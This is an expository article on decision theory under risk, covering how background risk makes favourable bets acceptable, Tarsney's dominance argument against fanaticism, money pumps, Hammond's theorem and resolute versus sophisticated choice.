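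A resolute agent that adopted its plan when young would carry it out to the end. A non-resolute agent judges its last choice in isolation, and may become more cautious as fewer gambles remain. Wilkinson notes that this matches the usual advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches, and that this shift would make sense even for someone who values every dollar equally.

Wilkinson also shows that agents needn't be resolute to take risks earlier in life. Stefánsson's players refuse because refusing leaves them with no risk. If even the cautious option is slightly risky, the later choices together create a spread of possible outcomes that can make an early gamble acceptable. Wilkinson's example replaces the sure cure with a 90% chance of one. The argument is sound, but under the p² rule the agent would need about 740,000 later choices of that kind before accepting the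 1% chance of 101 cures.

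## Background risk: how uncertainty already present changes the verdict

People already bear risks, such as losing a job, falling ill or seeing the price of their house fall. Economists call these background risks. An agent offered a bet is choosing between its background risk alone and the sum of the background and the bet. If the background is large and independent of the bet, an agent that dislikes spread may treat the bet almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, even if it is the only bet the agent is ever offered.

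### A single bet on top of existing risk

Suppose an agent subtracts half a standard deviation from the mean, and its background has a standard deviation of B. Independent variances add up, so accepting Samuelson's bet changes the agent's score by

50 − ½(√(B² + 150²) − B).

The agent accepts when the added spread, √(B² + 150²) − B, is below 100, which happens when B is above 62.5.

| Background standard deviation | Spread the bet adds | Change in score |
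|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | −25 |
| 62.5 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 62.1 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 44.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 49.4 |

Independent standard deviations combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so when one is much larger than the other, the total is barely larger than that one. If the background standard deviation B is much larger than the bet's 150, the bet adds about 150²/(2B) to the total, an amount proportional to the bet's variance.

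Background risk therefore removes the kink at certainty. This agent refuses the bet at every size when it has no background risk. Adding the risk makes it accept the bet with all payoffs multiplied by t whenever t is below B/62.5. If B is 10, it accepts an even chance of winning 30 or losing 15. The background risk also gives the agent a scale for judging whether stakes are small, which it previously lacked.

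The free ticket with a 1% chance of paying 100 also becomes acceptable once B is above 23.75. But this only partly fixes the rule, because an agent with a B of 1,000 still refuses a free 1% chance of any prize above about 4,200.

Under the p² rule, the shape of the background matters as well as its size. If the background is normally distributed, the agent accepts Samuelson's bet once B is above about 89. Suppose instead that the background is a single coin toss that wins or loses 10,000, and the bet is an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. The bet scores −47.5 on its own and changes the score by −21.25 when added to the coin toss, so the agent still refuses it, and would refuse any scaled-down version too. This is because the p² rule averages the worse of two draws. Half the time both draws have the same coin result, and in those cases the bet counts just as it would with no background.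 The kink disappears only if the background spreads its probability smoothly.

Independent background risk doesn't change the verdict under the variance rule, because the score of two independent gambles taken together is the sum of their separate scores. It also doesn't change the verdict under exponential expected utility, as long as the expectations are finite.

For the other agents, background risk also weakens Stefánsson's backward argument for refusing all hundred bets. If the half-standard-deviation agent still has an unresolved background risk above 62.5 when it reaches the last bet, it accepts that bet and the earlier ones too, without having to commit itself to anything.

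### The noise theorem

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves the far more general result that if lottery X has a higher mean than lottery Y, and both means are finite, some independent background risk Z makes X + Z stochastically dominate Y + Z. Every agent that respects dominance must then prefer X + Z, whatever its attitude to risk. Adding further independent risk never undoes the dominance. For any finite list of lotteries with different means and all moments finite, a single background risk can make each lottery dominate all those with lower means. Conversely, no background risk can make a lottery dominate one with an equal or higher mean.

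Samuelson's bet shows why the theorem is true. Pick any level s. The bet lifts the agent to s or above if the background is between s − 200 and s and the agent wins. It drags the agent below s if the background is between s and s + 100 and the agent loses. Winning and losing are equally likely, so accepting is dominant if, for every s,

P(s − 200 ≤ Z < s) > P(s ≤ Z < s + 100).

The first interval is twice as wide as the second, so if the density of Z were flat, the first probability would be twice the second and the inequality would hold easily. For other pairs of gambles, the area between their cumulative graphs, which equals the difference in their means, replaces these widths.

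No density can be flat everywhere, because the total probability is 1. In the lower tail it has to rise towards the centre, which favours the second interval. The inequality still holds if the density rises slowly enough, for example if it never changes by more than a factor of two within 300 units.

A Laplace distribution meets this kind of condition. Its density falls by the same percentage with each further unit from the centre, so its tails are thicker than those of a normal distribution. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 294 is enough to make Samuelson's bet dominant.

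Normal noise is never enough, however large, because its density falls by an ever larger percentage with each step further into the lower tail. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the inequality fails about 4,800 units below the mean. The chance of a result that bad is less than one in a million, but the bet slightly increases it, so an agent that cared only about avoiding such results would refuse. Noise with a fixed worst result is also not enough, because accepting the bet lowers the worst result by 100.

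A small chance of thick tails can be enough, however. Suppose the agent's background risk is normal with a standard deviation of $1,000, except for a 1% chance that it is Laplace with a standard deviation of $1,414. Samuelson's bet is then dominant. The proof of the theorem uses similar noise, which is usually normal but occasionally includes extra terms that thicken the tails. Noise of this type that is about 99% normal and has a standard deviation of $3,525 makes an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominant. Another construction, with a standard deviation of about $3,000, makes the lottery with the higher mean dominant in every pair that pays between −$10 and $10 and has means at least $1 apart.

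### How much background is enough

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple test that usually requires much less noise. Accepting a favourable bet X is dominant whenever R ≤ S, where R is the riskiness of the bet and S is the exponential size of the background risk. R is 1/α, where α is the degree of risk aversion at which an exponential expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to the bet. For Samuelson's bet, α is about 0.0048, so R is about 208. S is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which the background risk's density ever rises. For a Laplace distribution, S is the standard deviation divided by √2.

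The proof treats the background's own distribution as if it were a utility function.

1. Let G(a) be the chance that the background is at most a. If the agent accepts X, that chance becomes the expectation of G(a − X). Accepting is dominant if this expectation never exceeds G(a).
2. So accepting X is dominant if an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function G would refuse the reverse bet, −X, at every level of wealth.
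3. A risk-loving agent with the utility function e^(a/S) refuses −X exactly when R ≤ S.
4. Since the density of the background never rises faster than the rate 1/S, G is at least as risk-averse as that function everywhere. An agent with the utility function G therefore refuses −X too.

The table gives the background standard deviation above which an agent accepts various even-chance bets. The second column applies to the agent that subtracts half a standard deviation, and the other columns to every agent that respects dominance.

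| Win / lose | Half-standard-deviation agent | Any agent, Laplace | Any agent, logistic | Any agent, normal with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 100 | 63 | 294 | 377 | 4,563 |
| 11 / 10 | 55 | 156 | 200 | 3,319 |
| 110 / 100 | 546 | 1,557 | 1,997 | 10,498 |
| 550 / 500 | 2,731 | 7,785 | 9,984 | 23,526 |

The logistic distribution resembles the normal distribution but has thicker tails. The last column assumes normally distributed wealth with a mean of 100,000 and an agent whose wealth can't fall below zero, for example because it can declare bankruptcy. With this floor, the extreme lower tail no longer matters, so a normal background is enough. Some decision rules require less, and an agent that follows prospect theory with the usual parameter estimates accepts the 110/100 bet once a normal background has a standard deviation of 434, even without a floor.

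These figures depend only on the assumption that more money is better than less, so they also apply to expected-utility maximisers whose utility functions are concave in money. They hold even for the exponential agent, which respects dominance but never changes its answer because of background risk. If its α is high enough for it to refuse a bet, any background risk large enough to make that bet dominant gives it an expected utility of minus infinity whether it accepts or not, so its formula can't compare the two options. With a thinner-tailed background, both expectations are finite and the agent still refuses.

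### Why people still refuse small bets

Real background risks are often larger than the table requires. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in a fund tracking the American stock market has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles, and Stock Market Participation* (Barberis, Huang and Thaler, 2006) discusses a survey in which 71% of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500.

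Barberis and colleagues conclude that a wide range of utility functions, including many that violate independence, have trouble explaining why people refuse an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. An agent that values a gamble at its mean minus k times its standard deviation illustrates the difficulty. If it considers the bet alone, a k of 0.05 is enough for it to refuse. But if it also owns $1 million in shares, with a standard deviation of $150,000 over a year, the bet adds $25 to the mean and only about 92 cents to the standard deviation, so the agent refuses only if k is above 27. With k that high, it would also refuse an even chance of losing $3,000 or winning any amount, however large. Rabin found the same problem in expected utility theory, and the mean and standard deviation rule was supposed to avoid it.

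The difficulty disappears if people frame the new bet narrowly, ignoring the risks they already face. An earlier version, *Individual Preferences, Monetary Gambles and the Equity Premium* (Barberis, Huang and Thaler, 2003), went further, arguing that among the utility functions it considered, only those with narrow framing easily fit people's attitudes to both small and large bets. Narrow framing may also help to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. *The Loss Aversion / Narrow Framing Approach to the Equity Premium Puzzle* (Barberis and Huang, 2006) reports that models combining narrow framing with loss aversion can produce a large gap in returns while implying sensible attitudes to independent bets.

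Mu and colleagues show that if background risk is large enough, an agent can't refuse small favourable bets, respect dominance and take its background risk into account all at once. Since people do refuse such bets, and few theorists want to give up dominance, Mu and colleagues think that theories without narrow framing can't explain common behaviour. Their argument covers more rules than earlier ones did and makes no assumption about how people treat large bets, but it depends on the tails of the background risk. For example, Todd Sarver proposed preferences in 2018 that fit attitudes to both small and large gambles without narrow framing, provided that background risk is moderate.

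Narrow framing explains the refusals but doesn't make them reasonable. Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that unless a narrow framer has exponential-type preferences, it will make some choices that, taken together, are dominated by another available combination. The bank clients' answers are therefore weak evidence that they would dislike the added spread if they considered it together with the rest of their wealth.

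### Tarsney's use of the theorem

Christian Tarsney found the same effect independently. His *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes that an option is rationally permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it. Without background risk, this rule allows almost any attitude to risk. For example, an agent could choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because neither option dominates the other. But for an agent that cares about the total amount of value in the world, everything outside its control is background risk, and this greatly reduces the choices that the rule permits.

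Tarsney's main condition is that the background's density never rises or falls faster than some fixed percentage rate, so its tails are at least as thick as a Laplace distribution's. If that holds and the background is stretched far enough, the option with the higher mean becomes dominant. His basic example, an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, has the payoffs of Samuelson's bet divided by 100.

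Tarsney shows how little background risk is needed by using a Laplace distribution that puts 95% of its probability between −500 and 500 lives. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of causing one death, a chance p of saving two lives, and otherwise no effect. Its mean is positive when p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above 25.226%. So an agent that respects dominance can be only slightly more cautious than an expected-value maximiser.

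The agent has much more freedom when the mean depends on a small chance of a large gain. If the action might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its mean is positive when p is above 0.025%, but it becomes dominant only when p is above about 0.3%, twelve times as high. Increasing the gain further barely lowers this threshold, because a gain with probability p can raise the chance of reaching any given level by at most p, whatever its size, while the likely loss lowers that chance by an amount that depends only on the background. Thicker tails don't lower the thresholds either; a Cauchy distribution with the same 95% range raises them to about 26% for two lives and 0.95% for 2,000.

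Tarsney applies this to a choice between saving one life for certain and a tiny chance of making astronomically many future lives possible. The long shot can dominate only if its probability exceeds roughly one divided by the width of the background's middle half. He thinks this width is at least a billion lives, which puts the threshold at about one in a billion or lower. If the probability is 10⁻³⁰, an agent may choose either option, however many lives are at stake. This allows an agent to reject fanaticism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines in terms of arbitrarily small probabilities outweighing certain goods.

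A threshold of one in a billion may seem too demanding. Tarsney replies that the case for dominance is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about such gambles, so if a long shot turns out to be dominant, we should trust that result over our intuitions. This is persuasive if the background risk has the required shape, and he gives three reasons to think it does.

- Thinner tails would require absurd confidence. The agent would have to find one enormous total far more likely than the next one up, and ever more so as the totals grew, with no evidence to separate them.
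- Nobody knows how large the universe is. On one prior that cosmologists use for finite universes, the probability density of a volume V falls only as V^(−5/3), which is much slower than exponential.
- Uncertainty about the right distribution thickens the tails. If the agent gives any credence at all to a thick-tailed distribution, that distribution eventually dominates the far tails of the mixture.

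The second reason is a problem for rules that subtract a penalty from the mean. A distribution with tails that thick has no finite mean, so these rules can't rank any of the agent's options. Dominance can still rank some of them, but if the universe contains infinite value, even Tarsney's version needs a theory of how to compare infinite worlds, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

Tarsney defends the seemingly strange claim that beings in distant galaxies, whom nobody here can affect, can help determine whether someone ought to take a risk. He imagines Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist, choosing between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years, with none otherwise. Either choice seems reasonable. Tarsney then adds a box that, whichever option Methuselah chooses, will also give him a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from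 a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. The safe option no longer guarantees him 100 good years, so he can't choose it for that reason. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, including 100 years. For someone who counts all happy years equally, it makes no difference whether the random years come from a box or from another galaxy.

Thoma's argument that Buchak's theory comes close to expected utility depends on a lifetime of choices. If Tarsney is right about background risk, the same conclusion holds even for a single choice, and for every theory that respects dominance.

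### Background that moves with the bet

All these theorems require the background to be independent of the bet. If the two have a correlation of ρ, the half-standard-deviation agent accepts Samuelson's bet only when

B > 62.5 / (1 − 1.5ρ).

At a correlation of 0.5 the threshold is 250, and at two thirds or more no background is large enough to make the agent accept the bet. As B grows, the value of the bet approaches 50 − 75ρ instead of 50, so even a huge background no longer makes the agent neutral about spread. Someone whose job and savings both depend on one company therefore has a good reason to turn down a favourable bet on its shares.

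Correlation is also hard to rule out in Tarsney's moral cases, because the same doubt can affect both the project and the background. Someone unsure whether insects can suffer is unsure both how much good a project to help them would do and how much suffering the world already contains. The project does the most good if the background is worst, which makes it more attractive to a cautious agent. If the doubt is whether human lives are worth living, a project to create more of them does the most good when the background is best, which makes it less attractive to that agent.

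Background risk also changes the verdict only if the agent cares about the total. Wilkinson's donor, who can pay for one certain cure for blindness or a 1% chance of 101 cures, would have to face about 321,000 such choices to prefer the gamble under the p² rule. But if the donor cares about the total number of people cured, and the number cured by others is independent of the gamble and roughly normal, the donor will prefer the gamble even in a single choice once that number has a standard deviation of about 2,850. The worldwide uncertainty is surely larger than that. A donor who cares only about the difference their own money makes has no such background risk and can keep choosing the certain cure. But this donor is being cautious about their own record, and it is hard to see why people who need the operation should share that concern.

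## Sequences of choices, trades and money pumps

An agent that violates the independence axiom can rank two options one way before a draw and the opposite way once it knows part of the result. This happened with Samuelson's bets when they were offered one at a time. The agent wanted to take the whole series but, at the last bet, preferred to refuse. A trader who knows the agent's preferences can profit from such a reversal by making one offer before the draw and another after it.

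### Strong and weak money pumps

In *Money pumping*, Armstrong describes a money pump as a series of trades that brings an agent back to where it started. The agent accepts every trade and strictly prefers at least one of them, so it would pay a small fee for that one. The pump is strong if the agent ends up with exactly the assets and lotteries it had at the start and none of the lotteries has been drawn, so the exploiter can begin again at once. The pump is weak if lotteries are drawn along the way and the agent ends up where it would have been without trading, minus the fees. In that case, the exploiter can collect only once from each lottery.

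*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example of the strong kind. A new academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred post. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

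A strong money pump requires circular preferences. Armstrong shows that an agent with complete and consistent preferences is immune to strong pumps exactly when its preferences are transitive. The p² rule, Gul's rule and the standard-deviation rule each give every lottery a single score, so agents that follow them have transitive preferences and are immune to strong pumps.

For weak pumps, Armstrong restates independence in terms of two branches. If a mixture of A and C is better than a mixture of B and D in the same proportions, then A must be better than B, or C better than D. Given the other axioms, this version is equivalent to the usual one.

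1. Suppose the agent satisfies the axiom and trades its lottery for a better one before a draw. In at least one branch it then holds something better than it would have held without the trade. Later trades and draws can't remove this advantage from every branch, because the agent accepts only trades that are at least as good as what it has. So no exploiter can be sure of bringing it back to where it would have been.
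2. Suppose the agent violates the axiom. Then it prefers some mixture of A and C to the matching mixture of B and D, although A is no better than B and C is no better than D. The exploiter finds it holding B and D, and sells it A and C. After the draw the agent holds either A or C, and the exploiter swaps A back for B or C back for D. The agent accepts both trades and has paid for nothing.

### The p² agent and the Allais tickets

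In the 100-ticket version of the first Allais decision, the safe option and the gamble differ only on the first eleven tickets, where the gamble pays nothing on one and five million on each of the other ten. Suppose that someone draws a ticket and announces whether it is one of the first eleven before revealing its number. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an agent following the p² rule gives these scores:

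| When the agent compares the options | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| After hearing that the ticket is one of the first eleven | 1 | 1.65 |
| After hearing that it is not | 1 | 1 |

The middle row follows from the gamble's 10/11 chance of five million, which scores 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65.

The agent begins with the gamble. Before the draw, an exploiter offers the safe option in exchange for the gamble and a fee of 0.005. The agent accepts, since it values the safe option minus the fee at 0.995 and the gamble at 0.9901. If the ticket drawn is one of the first eleven, the exploiter offers the gamble back, and the agent would now pay up to 0.65 for it. The agent then has the gamble it started with and has paid twice. If the ticket is not one of the first eleven, the agent gets the million it would have got anyway but has paid the first fee, so it is worse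 off whichever ticket is drawn.

The Allais probabilities happen to suit the exploiter very well. If the probability of the announced event is ε instead of 11%, the most the agent will pay for the first switch is

(2/11)ε − (101/121)ε².

This reaches its maximum of 0.0099 when ε is about 10.9%. At 1% it is only 0.0017. Above about 21.8% it is negative, which means the agent prefers the gamble from the start and there is no reversal to exploit.

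### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The agent in this example was naive because it picked the plan that looked best before the draw without asking whether it would carry the plan out. An agent that knows every offer in advance can do better.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from its later choices, as the players in Stefánsson's game do. It refuses the first trade because it foresees that it would buy the gamble back and end up with the gamble minus two fees. Economists also call this consistent planning. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, shows that suitable assumptions about one agent's preferences over decision trees fully characterise this behaviour, so it need not be modelled as a game between successive selves.

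Foresight protects the agent from the first pump but not from every pump. In Gustafsson's version, the agent starts with the safe option and can pay 0.005 now to avoid any further offer. If it doesn't pay and the ticket is one of the first eleven, the exploiter will offer to swap the safe option for the gamble. The sophisticated agent knows that it would accept, so not paying is worth only 0.9901, and it pays. But it could have kept the safe option for nothing by refusing both to pay and to swap.

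Gustafsson's other pump uses both Allais choices. A fair coin decides whether the agent holds 2A, the 11% chance of a million, or 1B, the gamble above. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to replace 2A with 2B, or 1B with the sure million, for a fee of 0.005. An agent with Allais preferences accepts either offer. Before the toss, however, the exchanges don't change its overall chances, which are 45% for nothing, 50% for a million and 5% for five million. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will pay 0.005 for the same chances, so it pays 0.004 in advance to prevent the offers. This argument is the stronger of the two because it assumes only the two Allais preferences, backward reasoning and the principle that a smaller fee is better than a larger one.

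A resolute agent avoids all three pumps. It takes the safe option as planned, turns down the gamble after the announcement and pays nobody. Judged from the start, it gets 1, while the sophisticated agent gets 0.995. Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to turn down something worth 1.65 for something worth 1.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that this conflict is unavoidable for any agent that breaks independence. Etchart-Vincent states the theorem with three conditions in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (2002).

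- Dynamic consistency: the agent's choices as it moves through a decision tree match the plan it would pick if it had to commit itself to everything at the start.
- Consequentialism: a choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on what might have happened earlier. (This is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name.)
- Reduction: a lottery in several stages is exactly as good as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

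If an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences satisfies consequentialism and reduction, it is dynamically consistent exactly when it satisfies independence. To see why dynamic consistency implies independence, suppose that with probability p the agent will choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C. By consequentialism, it will choose A if it prefers A to B. By dynamic consistency, it must also prefer the plan of choosing A. By reduction, that plan is the mixture of A and C, and the alternative is the mixture of B and C. So if the agent prefers A to B, it prefers the first mixture to the second whatever C is, which is the independence axiom.

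An agent that breaks independence must therefore give up one of the three conditions. The sophisticated agent gives up dynamic consistency and the resolute agent gives up consequentialism. Giving up reduction is less common. An agent that does so could score the draw in stages. It would first replace the gamble on eleven tickets with its score of 1.65, then apply the p² rule to an 11% chance of 1.65 and an 89% chance of 1. The result is 1.008, so the agent prefers the gamble both before and after the announcement, and these trades can't pump it for money. But without an announcement the same gamble scores 0.9901, so the agent's choice depends on whether it learns the result in one step or two. The agent also no longer shows the Allais pattern when there is an announcement.

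Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, add to this stage-by-stage method the requirement that an agent who finds the axioms of rank-dependent rules convincing should obey them when evaluating a whole plan as well as each stage. They prove that a rank-dependent agent can then depart from expected utility in at most one stage of the tree, however long the tree is. The same holds for betweenness rules such as Gul's.

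### Risks already borne

Machina argued in 1989 that critics were wrong to impose consequentialism on agents without the independence axiom. Such an agent does not judge one branch of a lottery separately from the others. Etchart-Vincent quotes Machina as saying that consequentialism is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-EU maximizers reject". The agent may still take into account a risk it bore after the draw is over.

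His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. She replies that he has had his chance.

In the ticket example, this means the agent keeps applying its original rule to the whole lottery, including the 89 tickets that can no longer come up. After the announcement it still compares 1 with 0.9901, so it keeps the safe option. It needs no willpower, because on this account it never comes to prefer the gamble.

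The method becomes hard to use in longer trees because the agent has to remember everything that could have happened to it but didn't. Machina suggests, though, that the agent may ignore events from long ago once their influence has faded. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that the agent must also remember what it would have *chosen* in the branches that didn't happen.

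In Wakker's example, heads leads to a choice between X (an even chance of 112 or nothing), Y (an even chance of 100 or nothing) and Z (40 for sure). Tails leads to a choice between a gamble like Y and a sure 40. For an agent that follows prospect theory with the usual parameters, the best plan is X after heads and the gamble after tails, which scores 26.0. Suppose the coin lands heads, and an observer wants to know how the agent ranks Y and Z. If the observer holds the plan for tails fixed, Y scores higher than Z, 24.2 to 23.9. But if X had never been available, the best plan would have been to take 40 in both branches, which scores 25.7, so the agent would now choose Z. Wakker concludes that a resolute agent has to reconsider decisions it will never face, and he leaves open whether this is a discovery about resolute choice or an objection to it.

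### Is it rational to be resolute?

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice without relying on backward-looking preferences. His agent may be tempted to abandon its plan, but its earlier and later selves can see that they both do better by cooperating. Gustafsson's money pump against sophisticated agents is such a case. If the selves don't cooperate, the earlier one pays the exploiter and the later one receives 0.995 instead of the 1 it would get if they cooperated. Without an exploiter, however, the later self gains nothing by cooperating, and it can get 1.65 by ignoring the plan if the ticket is one of the first eleven.

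*Money-Pump Arguments* considers six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. Its main replies are these.

- If the agent follows its plan while preferring to leave it, it chooses against its own preference, which already includes everything it cares about. The benefit that justified adopting the plan doesn't help at this point. The alternative is no longer the 0.995 it would have had without a plan, but the 1.65 now on offer.
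- If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, then the original preferences needed replacing, which is what the money-pump argument was meant to show.
- If adopting the plan removes the agent's ability to leave it, the agent is facing a different decision problem, one with a commitment device. An exploiter can set a price on the device that makes it unattractive.
- If the agent cares about keeping to its plans, or about not being pumped, then this concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. But it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake, since the reasons for the plan have lapsed and the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

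These replies are strong against an agent that sees 1.65 and takes 1, but weaker against Machina's agent, which doesn't see 1.65. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach, and Machina rejects that principle. The problem for Machina's agent is that its concern is hard to explain. The mother has a good reason to remember the first toss, because it was fair to Benjamin and remains so after he loses. It's much less clear why someone holding one of the first eleven tickets should turn down the gamble because of a million that other tickets would have paid.

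In practice, few people seem to be resolute. According to Etchart-Vincent, the few experiments available by 2002 found that people largely kept consequentialism and systematically violated dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues had people bet on an urn whose contents were partly unknown, both before and after receiving a signal. Most of those who disliked unknown probabilities violated at least one of the two principles, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency.

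### Paying not to know

Free information never harms an expected-utility maximiser, because the agent can always act as it would have acted without the information. A sophisticated agent that breaks independence doesn't have this guarantee.

Suppose the p² agent must choose between the safe option and the gamble, and someone offers to tell it beforehand, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. Without the announcement, it takes the safe option and scores 1. With the announcement, it chooses the gamble if the ticket is one of the first eleven, and otherwise it gets a million whichever option it chooses. Before the draw, this is equivalent to choosing the gamble outright, which scores 0.9901. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.0099 in score to avoid hearing the announcement. In the second Allais decision it has no reason to avoid it, because it prefers the gamble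 with or without the announcement.

A resolute agent has no reason to pay in either case. It can listen and then do what it planned.

Hill (2013), in a draft about agents that do not know the relevant probabilities, argues that dynamic consistency should apply only to the contingencies an agent itself envisages and plans for, not to those a theorist picks out. Dynamic consistency is then compatible with both consequentialism and violations of expected utility, and free information never has a negative value as long as accepting it does not compromise other information. Hill (2020), the published version, attributes the usual view to a mistake in how economists formalised the principle. The drawback seems to be that an agent's attitude to a gamble can depend on which announcements it expects.

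### Why unlikely events bring expected utility back

*Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) proved that if a dynamically consistent agent has differentiable preferences, those preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low enough probability. This applies to agents that remember past risks in Machina's way.

The reason is the straight-line approximation that makes smooth rules look like expected utility for small changes. Suppose that an event with probability ε has happened and that the agent would otherwise have received the lottery F. It now ranks any option R by the score of the original mixture,

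V(εR + (1 − ε)F).

If ε is small, this mixture is very close to F, whatever R is. Replacing one option with another is then a small change to F, and the agent judges it by the expectation of its local utility function at F. The change is small, even if the options are far apart, because the agent once gave a low probability to having to choose between them.

This effect is easy to see with the p² rule's two draws, which almost never both fall inside the event when it is rare. The agent therefore compares each possible result of R mainly with results from F rather than with other results of R. The spread of R, which the agent dislikes when R is a bet on its own, then has almost no effect on the calculation.

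Suppose the event has happened and the agent can now take or refuse Samuelson's bet. Otherwise, it would have ended up somewhere between −1,000 and 1,000, with every level equally likely. Its local utility function is x − x²/2000, which has an expected value of 37.5 for the bet. The table gives the exact change in the original score from accepting the bet, divided by the probability of the event.

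| Original probability of being offered the bet | Value of accepting |
|---|---|
| 100% | −25 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 6.25 |
| 10% | 31.25 |
| 1% | 36.9 |

The agent holds no other risk when it decides, so this is not an effect of background risk, though it may look like one. A background risk would be added to the bet's payoff, whereas the results between −1,000 and 1,000 are part of a probability mixture with the bet. Those results can no longer happen, and they affect the choice only because the agent still counts them.

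Almost every situation an agent ends up in was unlikely from the standpoint of a plan made early in its life. If the agent keeps counting all the risks it has borne, its preferences in most later decisions will be nearly linear, which leaves very little room for the Allais pattern. Machina's defence protects such an agent from money pumps but removes much of the behaviour he was defending. However, the agent does not become neutral about spread in its underlying utility. In the example, it maximises the expectation of x − x²/2000, not of x.

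The result depends on the local utility function distinguishing between the outcomes at stake, and under the p² rule it sometimes does not. If the agent would otherwise be certain to receive nothing, and R offers only gains, the score of the mixture is ε² times the score of R. The agent then ranks such options as if it faced them alone, however unlikely the event was.

Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, found a more general limit. An agent can have a separate set of preferences at each point in a decision tree and satisfy both reduction and dynamic consistency without approaching expected utility. One indifference curve has to be straight, but the others can have any shape. Dynamic consistency only requires the agent to be unwilling to leave its plan, which restricts how it compares the planned option with the alternatives but not how it ranks the alternatives among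 themselves. Segal connects the straight curve with a reference point against which people judge gains and losses. Border and Segal's theorem still largely holds as a prediction of what the agent will do, because an agent that keeps to its plan never has to act on its ranking of the options it rejected.

### An agent on guard

Armstrong ends *Money pumping* with a different way that an agent can come to act as the axiom requires. An agent that violates independence can foresee that someone will try to pump it and allow for this when it values the first trade. In such situations it behaves as if it satisfied independence, which Armstrong calls "arbitraged independence". One reader of the post thought that the pumps were simply arbitrage, the practice of profiting from inconsistent prices, which tends to remove those inconsistencies.

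The ticket example shows how this could work. Suppose competition among many exploiters drives their fees almost to zero, as Etchart-Vincent expects in an open market. If there is always an announcement about the first eleven tickets and someone ready to trade after it, a naive agent ends up with the gamble on those tickets in both Allais decisions, whatever it chose at first. A sophisticated agent knows this and has no reason to pay for the safe option beforehand. Either way, the agent's final holdings don't show the Allais pattern, though its choices would if it could bind itself. The holdings depend only on whether it prefers the gamble on eleven tickets to a sure million, as independence requires.

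Sophistication protects an agent only partly, because a sophisticated agent is still willing to pay an exploiter to go away. A resolute agent loses no money to exploiters, but it still doesn't choose as an expected-utility maximiser would, since it takes the safe option in one Allais decision and the gamble in the other.

Armstrong also warned against treating every such payment as a loss. If uncertainty makes someone anxious, a trader who removes it for a fee is providing a service. He observed that people tend to see the trade as a service at the time and to feel exploited afterwards, especially when it happens repeatedly. He also noted that people who violate the axioms seem to lose only moderate amounts. Etchart-Vincent suggests this is because people who notice they are being pumped can stop trading.

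### Growth rates, updateless agents and the 2026 debate

The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) combined many of these arguments into a case for abandoning expected utility. It argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary to protect an agent from exploitation, because Hammond's theorem does not rule out resolute choice. The essay at first described sophisticated agents as immune too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, they can still be money-pumped, and the author added a correction.

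The essay defends the Allais choices by arguing that a large safety net makes it sensible to take more risk with the rest of a lottery. Another reader pointed out that people do the opposite in the Allais choices, playing safe when the other 89 tickets pay a million and gambling when those tickets pay nothing. The p² agent does the same, so if its choices are reasonable, the safety net can't be the reason.

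The essay's main example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. Its agents maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This means maximising expected wealth when gains and losses add up, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they compound, as in the gamble that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. The essay concludes that the agent's ranking of two gambles can depend on the process that a common third component belongs to, which independence forbids.

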